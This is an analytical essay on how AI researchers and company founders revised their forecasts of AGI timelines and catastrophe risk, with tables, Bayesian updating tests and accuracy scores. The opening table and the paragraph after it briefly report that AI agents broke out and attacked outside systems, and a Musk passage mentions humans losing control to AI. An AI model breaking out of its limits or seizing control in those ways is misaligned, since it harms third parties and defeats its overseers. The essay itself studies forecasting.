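| Bengio, 2023: superhuman AI sooner, catastrophe more plausible | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Mostly old arguments that he stopped dismissing | The race between companies |
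| Bengio, early 2026: more hopeful about control | Not a reason for hope | His own mathematical work | Hope that evidence would bring countries together |
| Bengio, autumn 2026: more alarmed about the race | Agents that broke out and attacked other systems | None stated | Companies racing to automate AI research; slow regulation |
| Hendrycks, 2021 to 2023: from about 20% to above 80% | Unknown | Possibly his paper on natural selection | Unknown, though the paper is about competition |

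Outsiders could see most of the evidence that changed Bengio's views in 2023 and in autumn 2026. They could use the chatbots, and the companies publicly confirmed that agents had broken into outside systems. But his optimism in early 2026 came from work inside his own organization that he had not yet published in full.

### When the forecaster runs the programme

A founder's growing optimism about their own plan is little independent evidence that it works. LawZero needs money and staff, and Bengio asked for both in the 80,000 Hours interview in April. In his October essay, he told the researchers he was urging to leave that groups like LawZero needed "people like you". By then he was saying that the danger was severe and that LawZero's plan could succeed, and a nonprofit of this kind raises money most easily if donors believe both.

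Bengio told 80,000 Hours that everyone, academics included, wants to feel good about their work and so leans towards thinking it beneficial. That bias made him too relaxed about deep learning for years, and it could now make him too confident in Scientist AI. He also has an emotional stake. He said that "what saved me from all that anxiety" was deciding to do something about it (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*).

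A reader can give Bengio's optimism some weight while allowing for his position as a founder. Suppose a founder would announce growing confidence 90% of the time if the plan works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A reader who gave the plan a 10% chance of working would raise that to only about 14% after the announcement. If an outside expert would endorse the plan 60% of the time when it works and 10% when it doesn't, the expert's endorsement would raise the same 10% to 40%. Goldman reports that Bengio admits few people who study catastrophic AI risk share his optimism.

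The best reply is that he knows the plan better than anyone, and that other people can check a proof whatever his motives. But in April he said he had not yet "put out the math", and gave this as one reason AI companies were not investing in the idea. A proof would also establish only that an AI trained under certain conditions is safe. It can't show that engineers will meet those conditions with a real model or finish in time, and critics quoted by 80,000 Hours doubt both.

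Bengio has proposed experiments that could provide evidence against his approach. LawZero would train small models from scratch by his method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size on honesty and ability. It would also retrain an existing model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The comparison has already proved difficult because most of the open models his team tried score worse on standard benchmarks after almost any retraining. He suspects their makers trained them to do well on those benchmarks.

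Bengio's alarm in 2023 is less open to the charge of self-interest than his later optimism. It came before LawZero existed, and it meant admitting that the work he was famous for might do great harm. Hendrycks is harder to judge because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, between his two estimates. His growing alarm may have led him to start campaigning, or may have resulted from it. In his defence, the campaign did not need such a high estimate. The center's statement gives no probability, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 5% could sincerely sign it.

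LawZero has since gained some outside support. In April it had raised about $35 million and needed billions to build a full-scale model. Bengio wrote that by October, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. Governments have their own reasons to fund the work, since he had argued that countries like Canada could use safer AI to overtake the leading companies. The money will pay for tests of the idea but doesn't indicate how they will turn out.

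## Company founders' dates for human-level AI: moved, dropped or kept

Bengio and Hendrycks told the public that they had changed their minds. Company founders have a commercial reason to keep quiet about such changes, since a missed date can embarrass them in front of investors. Four founders have given enough dates to check: Elon Musk of xAI, Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Musk is the only one who has clearly replaced a missed date with a later one, apparently without mentioning the first. Legg has kept nearly the same date since 2009. Goertzel and Mostaque have made too few predictions about the same event at different times to show whether their dates changed.

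### When a revision counts as unacknowledged

Before calling a revision unacknowledged, a researcher needs two statements in the founder's own words that still conflict after their events, deadlines and statistics have been matched. It is worth looking for an acknowledgement only after that. One is most likely to appear in the later statement itself, in long interviews given after the first deadline passed, or in news stories that compare the two dates, since a journalist who notices a contradiction may ask about it.

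The founder has to refer to the old date and say that it has changed. A general remark about being fallible is not enough, because it doesn't identify which forecast failed. For Musk, the search included news reports about the missed date and the full transcript of a long July 2026 interview. No comparable search has been done for Goertzel or Mostaque, so the label cannot apply to them.

### Musk's moving deadline

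Musk's predicted date for human-level AI moved closer after he launched xAI. At the end of May 2022, he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, as Fortune (2022) reported. He launched xAI the following year with about a dozen people. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", which meant the end of 2025. In May he answered "Next year" when asked how long AGI would take.

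Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's April forecast was earlier than the 2029 date and gave his reason, that the chip shortage was easing. Musk has made no known comment on the 2029 date itself.

At the end of 2025, no AI fitted Musk's description. The best systems could win gold at the mathematics olympiad, but they still failed at most work that takes a person days. Musk evidently agreed that AGI had not arrived, because he kept predicting it. Gizmodo (2025) reported in December that he thought xAI could achieve AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he said it would come in 2026.

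The January deadline is still a few weeks away. AI now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so Musk might already be right under a generous definition of AGI, but he did not supply a definition. He has since worded his predictions differently. On 31 August he posted that AI would be superhuman at every purely digital task by the end of 2027, excluding work that involves "shaping atoms". Two weeks later, somebody asked him how close Grok 4.8, a coming xAI model, was to AGI. He replied that Grok 5 would be AGI but gave no date, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

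The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 and concludes that Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. This is a little unfair to Musk, since the 2027 event may be harder to achieve. An AI could be smarter than any one person overall and still lose to the best specialist at some digital task. The move from 2025 to 2026 is a better example because Musk used the term AGI both times.

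Musk has also repeatedly forecast when AI will exceed all humans combined. In April 2024 he expected this in five years, or 2029. In January 2026 he was confident it would happen by 2030. In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said "around five years", or about mid-2031. His predicted date moved twenty-seven months later between the first and last statements, which is also how far apart he made them. None of the three dates has passed.

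Journalists have had trouble distinguishing AGI from AI that surpasses human intelligence. In March 2026 Musk agreed with a social media post predicting that AI would surpass human intelligence in about three years. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) described this as consistent with his forecast of AGI around 2026, which is true only if surpassing human intelligence means going far beyond AGI.

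In the July interview, Musk said that AI was "pretty much happening as I thought it would" and that his "batting average is very good". He conceded that his predictions come true "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". He did not mention 2025, and there was no more specific admission in the news search results, so the change from 2025 to 2026 counts as unacknowledged. Marcus complains that the media rarely challenge Musk on such changes, though Gizmodo and Electrek (2026) both did, and Electrek listed the AGI dates he had missed or moved.

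Musk also declined to repeat his probability of catastrophe in the same interview. In 2025 he had put the chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, asked whether he had changed his view, and he said only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked whether it was still 10–20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) printed "not zero" beside the old figure, so readers could not tell that he had declined to confirm it.

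Musk explained his more cheerful tone by saying that he could see no way to stop AI, so he had decided to "look on the bright side" and enjoy the ride. That change of attitude would make sense at any level of risk. He also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees. If he meant that people could not regain control, he was giving an AI takeover better than even odds while predicting an "age of amazing abundance".

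### Goertzel's range and the year in the headlines

Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularize the term AGI, has spoken about its arrival for much longer than most founders. His record here begins with a talk in Panama in early 2024, because no dated forecast of his from the 2000s has turned up. In the talk, he said people would most likely build human-level AI in 2029 or 2030, and possibly as soon as 2027. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* gives his range as three to eight years, or 2027 to 2032.

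Live Science and Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* both put Goertzel's earliest year in the headline. If 2027 ends without human-level AI, somebody will probably add him to a list of failed forecasters for a date he considered only possible. *AI 2027* received similar treatment for its most likely year.

In an undated interview with TechRadar, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in "three to five years" and noted that this was close to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. That means 2027 to 2029 if he spoke in 2024, or 2029 to 2031 if he spoke in 2026. Either range is compatible with what he said in Panama, so the interview is not a revision, and the years he considers most likely are still ahead.

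Kurzweil's date may also have influenced Musk, who gave the same year, 2029, in a 2022 forecast and told The Economist that Kurzweil's predictions had been "remarkably accurate". The founders' agreement on 2029 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had clearly reached the date independently.

### Mostaque on programmers and the coin toss

Mostaque predicted that in five years "there will be no programmers" when he was running Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hot Air's *Learn to code?* (2023) reported the prediction in the first week of July 2023, which puts the deadline in July 2028. He made the same prediction to an audience at Goldman Sachs, where he pointed out that ChatGPT could pass Google's exam for a senior software engineer.

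Taken literally, Mostaque's forecast means there will be no programmers, but AI companies still employ a great many. A weaker version, in which hardly anyone needs to write code by hand, looks far more plausible now than in 2023. Musk told The Economist that AI already writes software better than at least 90% of professional engineers. With nineteen months to go, the weaker version may come true without programmers disappearing.

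By 2026 Mostaque had left Stability AI and was making a broader claim. In a podcast interview published on 9 July (Issa, 2026, *EMAD MOSTAQUE*), he spoke of "a thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant", which runs to early April 2029. This is compatible with his earlier forecast, since programmers could be gone by July 2028 and everyone else's job could become irrelevant nine months later.

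His AGI dates seem to conflict much more sharply. According to a published summary of the July interview, he predicted AGI in three to four years. In a conversation later that summer, Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, he defined AGI as AI that one can't tell from a human worker on the other side of a screen, and thought AI had already exceeded that. He more likely used a different definition than moved his date from about 2030 into the past within weeks, because the July summary groups AGI with capable humanoid robots.

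Mostaque has kept his p(doom) at 50%. In a December 2024 post, which *If Anyone Builds It* reprints, he gave that figure over "an undefined time period" and tied it to the approach developers were taking at the time. He repeated it in July 2026 and in a later conversation.

During those nineteen months, Mostaque had a good reason to raise his estimate. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but by 2026 he thought it was too late for one. He argued that models needing less computing power than the limits once discussed are already dangerous, and he did not know how anyone could now pause. As the treaty example at the start showed, a forecaster who stops expecting a slowdown should raise an unconditional estimate unless something else has improved. Mostaque put more stress on defences against AI than before, but he did not claim that they had offset the lost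 chance of a pause.

Yampolskiy asked Mostaque what his 50% meant. Mostaque called p(doom) shorthand for how worried he was, more a "conversation starter" than anything, and said nobody could really quantify such things. On that reading, his 50% means that he is very worried and does not know what will happen, which could remain true through almost any news.

### What Legg's constancy shows

In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036 (Al Fin, 2009, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*). At the end of 2011, he wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

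He still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in October 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. The two numbers are not quite the same statistic, because 2028 was the mean in 2011 and the median in 2023. In a log-normal distribution the median lies between the mode and the mean:

median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

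Counting from the end of 2011 to the middle of each year, the mode is 13.5 years away and the mean 16.5, so the median is

13.5^(1/3) × 16.5^(2/3) ≈ 15.4 years,

or about mid-2027. Legg had therefore moved his median later by perhaps a year, or had simply rounded.

In late 2025 Shane Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, but for what he called "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. That puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. In 2010 Legg had described the event he was forecasting as "roughly human level AGI". This is closer to minimal AGI, so he has probably kept his forecast, though a reader who took the old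 date to mean full AGI would see a delay of several years.

Keeping the same date for so long can require a good deal of updating. If Legg had kept the 2011 curve and learned only that human-level AI had not yet arrived, his median would have moved to early 2029 by October 2023 and to mid-2030 by the end of 2025. To stay at 2028, he needed encouraging news about AI to offset that shift, and the progress of language models could have provided it.

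Legg may also have stopped re-examining his date for human-level AI. Two of his intermediate forecasts proved too early. In 2009 he expected computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first machine on the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers to reach that speed did so in 2022. In 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm, came close in 2022, more than two years late and without sound processing. Either delay might have led him to move his main date later. He may have decided that faster progress elsewhere offset these delays, but he has published no calculation showing this.

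Kokotajlo's record is much less tidy, but readers can see what persuaded him in 2025 and 2026. They can learn less from Legg about how to respond to evidence, even if his date proves better. There is also a selection effect, because people remember Legg's 2011 forecast now that it looks good, while forecasters who stubbornly kept a bad date from the same period get less attention.

Legg's forecast looks good. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives AI that matches top experts a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and minimal AGI is an easier target. Legg came within a few years of that with fifteen years less evidence. He was never as exact about the danger. Asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

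### Whether founders' dates serve their companies

An early date for AGI is useful to someone building a company. It gives investors a reason to accept losses now, and engineers a reason to think that joining in two years may be too late. The best date is near enough to create urgency but too far away for anyone to check before the money arrives. Fortune observed in 2024 that Musk's forecasts tend to be premature when he has a product to sell, and recalled his promises about self-driving Teslas and flights to Mars. Electrek linked his AGI claims of March 2026 to Tesla's falling sales, and Marcus thinks Musk's errors always favour his share price. The Economist noted in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that his new optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had sold shares to the public the month before.

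Measuring how far ahead each founder was looking gives the suspicion some support:

| Founder | When | Event | Date given | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2011 | Human-level AGI, median | mid-2027 | about 15 years |
| Legg | October 2023 | AGI, 50% chance | 2028 | about 5 years |
| Legg | late 2025 | Minimal AGI, 50% chance | 2028 | about 2 years |
| Musk | May 2022 | AGI, most likely | 2029 | about 7 years |
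| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | 20 months |
| Musk | January 2026 | AGI | 2026 | under 12 months |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 | 16 months |

Legg's date has come steadily closer. Musk's was seven years away before he founded xAI and has stayed less than two years away since. A sales motive may have contributed to that change, but GPT-4 also came out between his first two statements. Lifland, who had no AI company to promote, moved his median twelve years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, so Musk's jump to 2025 could have been an honest overreaction to the same news. A sales motive is a better explanation for his silence about the missed date than for his choice of it.

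The other founders fit the theory less well. Legg chose his years before DeepMind existed, so he can't have picked them to raise money for it. Mostaque kept making bold forecasts after he left Stability AI, although he still has books and a plan for nationally owned AI utilities to promote. Telling people that a technology has a 50% chance of killing them is also unlikely to help sell it, unless they mainly hear that it is powerful.

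The strongest evidence against dismissing company leaders is Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, which found theirs only slightly too fast and those of most other groups too slow. One forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was too fast but still informative. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, programmers outside the AI companies were still writing much of their own code, so the first prediction was wrong for code as a whole. As of December 2026, however, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Someone who believed Amodei but allowed an extra year would have been better prepared for that than someone who ignored him because he had a product to sell.

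Leaders have an advantage in forecasting the next half-year because they see models months before the public does, so their forecasts partly describe what their own staff are already using. The advantage is smaller for longer forecasts, and Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be a harder test. Musk's 2024 forecast was wrong even though it covered only twenty months. He predicted AI "smarter than any one human" and proposed no test for it, while Amodei predicted a share of code, which companies can count.

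## What triggered the revisions and whether they look like learning

Musk's 2025 date has passed, and it was wrong. Most of the other estimates concern future events, so for now readers can judge revisions to them only by what prompted each one and whether the series of changes looks like learning. Other forecasts, on shorter-term questions, already have results.

### The revisions side by side

| Person and period | Direction | Size | Stated trigger | Outcome |
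|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, after 2001 | Date dropped | Range of 2005–2020 abandoned | Disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier | Withdrawn |
| Hendrycks, 2021 to 2023 | More worried | About 20% to above 80% | None found | Acknowledged without reasons |
| Bengio, 2023 | Earlier | Superhuman AI in 5–20 years, not 20–100 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Bengio, early 2026 | More hopeful | No number | His own mathematical work | Acknowledged with reasons |
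| Kokotajlo, 2025 to January 2026 | Later | AGI median from 2027 to December 2030 | Colleagues' arguments, slower progress, a new model | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | Later | AGI median from 2031 to 2035 | Errors in the old model, a new model | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Later | Automated AI research before 2029: 25% to 15% | No leap in progress by GPT-5 | Acknowledged with reasons |
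| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Earlier | Same event: 15% to 26% | Better coding models, his own experiments | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Kokotajlo, April and August 2026 | Earlier | Automated Coder median from late 2029 to November 2027 | New models and measurements, revenue | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Lifland, April and August 2026 | Earlier | Automated Coder median from early 2032 to January 2030 | New models and measurements, revenue | Acknowledged with reasons |
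| Kokotajlo and Lifland, November 2026 | Earlier | A year or more | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic | Acknowledged with reasons |
| Christiano, 2023 to 2026 | Earlier | 15% by 2030 to 1 in 3 within a year, for differently defined AI | Automated research, mathematics results, METR's report | Change of view acknowledged with reasons; change from the old figures unacknowledged |
| Erdil, April 2025 to November 2026 | Earlier | Median from 2045 or later to 2040 | None found | Unacknowledged |
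| Musk, 2024 to January 2026 | Later | AGI from 2025 to 2026 | None found | Unacknowledged |
| Legg, 2011 to 2025 | None | About 2028 throughout | None | Unchanged |
| Mostaque, 2024 to 2026 | None | 50% throughout | None | Unchanged |

Nine of these entries include full reasons, and seven of the nine belong to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, who read and comment on each other's work. Most of what outsiders can learn about why forecasters change their minds therefore comes from these three people. Erdil's label is provisional because he may have explained the change somewhere less prominent than the opening of an interview.

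Legg may have held his forecast steady for longer than the table suggests. According to elifland and colleagues, by about 2000 both he and Kurzweil were predicting AGI in the late 2020s. They also report an older revision by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

### What prompted them

New models and benchmark scores prompted more of these revisions than anything else. They led Bengio to revise his estimates in 2023, Greenblatt to revise his in both directions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland to revise theirs in the spring of 2026. Outsiders can use the same scores to argue that a revision is too large for the evidence, as one of Greenblatt's readers did. A single release is also a noisy signal, because the company may be withholding a better model.

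The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 more because it found errors in its forecasting model than because of news about AI. Finding such errors provides no new information about AI. The group suspects that its surprise in November 2026 came from another error, which had made its dates too late.

Inside information has mattered more since the start of 2026. Kokotajlo mentioned private information in January, and Bengio's optimism came from mathematics he had not yet published in full. METR's report, which influenced the AI Futures Project and Christiano, left out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't evaluate such evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust the person who saw it.

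Politics changed Bengio's tone in autumn 2026, but it didn't change any date or percentage in the table. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so news about treaties can't change it. It is more surprising that nobody in the table has published a new probability of catastrophe and named a political event as the reason, since an unconditional estimate should depend heavily on whether governments act.

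### How far the forecasters copy one another

The remaining trigger is colleagues' arguments, which make it hard to count how many people have reached a view independently. Kokotajlo revised his estimate in February 2025 because of Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling, and again that August because of a conversation with Greenblatt. A year later, he chose one of his model's inputs partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In November 2026, METR's report influenced Christiano, who then influenced Häggström through an interview. Häggström had written a week earlier that he was already shortening his timelines, and he took the interview as "further fuel".

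Deferring to a better-informed colleague is often sensible, and it can make each person's forecast more accurate. The trouble is for a reader who counts heads. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with each other, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 / 3.4, or about one and a half. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but several of its members reacted to the same report within two weeks.

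They don't simply copy each other, though. Greenblatt discussed Anthropic's early-2027 date with Kokotajlo and Lifland and still gave it only about a 6% chance. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart as recently as August, but by November they had converged on 2027 for a harder milestone. Shared evidence could explain that agreement as easily as copying could. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what each man thought before they talked.

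### What rational revisions look like

A Bayesian is someone who revises probabilities by the standard rule for weighing new evidence. A Bayesian's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research before 2029, and an important model is due next month. There is a 10% chance that it will be a breakthrough and raise the figure to 84%. Otherwise the figure will slip to 24%. The average is

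0.1 × 84% + 0.9 × 24% = 30%.

This forecaster can rationally think the number will probably fall next month, because the unlikely rise would be much larger than the likely fall. But if the average of next month's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, came to 40%, the forecaster should say 40% today. Nobody should be able to predict which way the revisions will go on average from the forecaster's last revision or anything else already known.

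Kokotajlo's record looks somewhat predictable by this standard. His median moved earlier four times up to 2022, then later four times up to January 2026, and has moved earlier three times since. It changed direction only twice in ten opportunities. If every move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would occur about 5% of the time. Lifland's record, leaving out the possible change in January 2026, has two changes in nine opportunities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 9% of the time. People who respond too little to each piece of news and make up the rest later would be expected to produce long runs like these. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", but a forecaster can move in both directions over two years and still be predictable from one revision to the next.

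The evidence is weak, however. Some of the moves involve different milestones, and the two men rely on so much of the same evidence that their records count for little more than one. Median dates also don't have to obey the martingale property, even when the forecaster is entirely rational. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2050, and expect to learn next year which is right. The median is 2028 and can only stay there or jump to 2050, so any revision must be to a later date.

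### A test based on how much a forecast moves

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that an outsider can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian,

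expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*).

Two tosses of a fair coin show why. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start (0.25 × 0.75).

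Now take a forecaster who gives 50%, then 20%, 60% and 30% for the same event. The movement is

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34,

while uncertainty has fallen by only

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.04.

The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal and learned very little.

The two sides have to match only on average, over many forecasts, so a mismatch in one forecaster's path doesn't show irrationality. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an expected movement of no more than 0.25, and movement can't be negative. These facts alone allow a total of 0.34 or more in up to 0.25 / 0.34 ≈ 74% of cases. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single path with a total of about 2.07 would be enough to reject rationality at the 5% level, and they suspect the true threshold is nearer 1.31. A single path that hardly moves is even weaker evidence of irrationality. They give the example of a politician who will win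 an election if he avoids a gaffe every day until the vote. An observer's confidence should rise slightly each day without a gaffe, so if the politician wins, the total movement is tiny.

Greenblatt is one of the few people in the table who gave at least three probabilities for nearly the same event and deadline. His figures of 25%, 15% and 26% give a movement of about 0.022, and his uncertainty rose slightly. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement across all forecasts is at least 3, which would take more than a hundred records like his.

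Revisions to dates are harder to test than revisions to probabilities because there is no natural limit on how far a date can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revisions, however large, could be likely for some rational forecaster, even when the forecast is a mean date, which obeys the martingale property. A ten-year swing in the mean is small for someone who thinks AGI could arrive in 2027 or in 2300, but should be impossible for someone sure that it will arrive within five years. The test works for means if the forecaster also publishes the spread of possible dates, because the squared changes should then match the fall in variance. It can't be run on a series of medians alone.

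Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. Prices in a large sports betting market were close to the rational benchmark. Ordinary forecasters apparently change their minds somewhat too much, so a little excess movement in the record of someone forecasting AI risk would not be unusual.

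### Scores on questions with answers

A forecaster can revise in a rational pattern and still be wrong, so the other check is accuracy. Part of Todd's October 2026 review was an audit of his own forecasts. He compared an article from March 2025 and his answers to the LEAP forecasting panel that August with what had happened since, and with the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the public.

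In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also far too low. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were above the panel's average. He did better on METR's time horizon at 80% success, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looks about right. Most of the other panelists forecast three hours, which AI reached in April.

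The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

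Todd blames two mistakes for his early forecasts. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misread benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. When company leaders say something will happen in six months, he advises expecting it in six to 18.

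His review is a limited test of anyone's forecasting skill, because he didn't write the March 2025 numbers as formal forecasts and nearly all the questions depended on whether one fast trend would continue. A forecaster who guessed right about that trend would have done well on most of the questions.

Epoch AI had a larger and tidier sample of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025 in an AI Digest survey. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. Most of them came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and the AI Futures Project helped write up the results.

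| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
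| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on money and public opinion. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Months later, Todd gave a lower number for a date one year after theirs. This is some evidence that people who expected AGI soon had a better sense of benchmark progress than the wider panel Todd joined.

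But in Epoch AI's sample, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected them later, by a margin that could easily be chance. A person can predict benchmark scores well and still doubt, as Erdil does, that they show much about replacing human workers. Accuracy on near-term forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer Kokotajlo's date for AGI to Erdil's.

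The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is twice the squared gap between the forecast and 100% when the event happens. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, and averages

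(0.32 + 0.245 + 0.98) / 3 ≈ 0.52

here. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.5. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but they are the closest thing in either review to a test of forecasting danger.

Neither review can show whether the revisions in the table moved towards the truth, because the events haven't happened. The 2025 moves to later dates look like mistakes at present. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have all reversed theirs, and AI progress has since beaten most forecasts. But they faced the same uncertainty that misled Todd, and it was reasonable to expect a burst of fast progress to fade, even if that expectation now seems wrong.

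### Small steps and large ones

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied whether people's revision habits predict their accuracy, using 515 people who answered 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.292 (lower is better), against 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The average change was 20 percentage points, but 11 for superforecasters, who made about five forecasts per question while others made two.

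Making smaller revisions doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. Small changes were associated with accuracy mainly because people whose first forecast was good had less to correct. People who revised frequently became more accurate as a question went on. In a randomized experiment, about an hour of training in methods such as starting from historical base rates made people's changes 12% smaller and improved their forecasts. The researchers describe the experiment in Scientific American.

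These forecasters moved slightly too little by one measure, while Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement by another. Both can be true if people overreact to minor news and underreact to major news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). An AI forecaster with the same habit would revise too much after each model release and be slow to accept a lasting change in the trend.

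Greenblatt's changes of 10 and 11 points are about the size of a typical superforecaster's. Hendrycks's single change of at least 60 points is more like those of the least accurate forecasters. People who actively repeated their old forecast were also slightly less accurate, which counts a little against Mostaque and Legg, although Legg's date currently looks good. This is weak evidence about any one person. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to fields where news arrives in a few large steps, such as drug trials. AI may be such a field, since a single model or report can contain most of a season's information.

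### Whether the November revisions were overdue

Mowshowitz thought many people who revised in November 2026 were late to do so. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago", he wrote, and asked whether they had really needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

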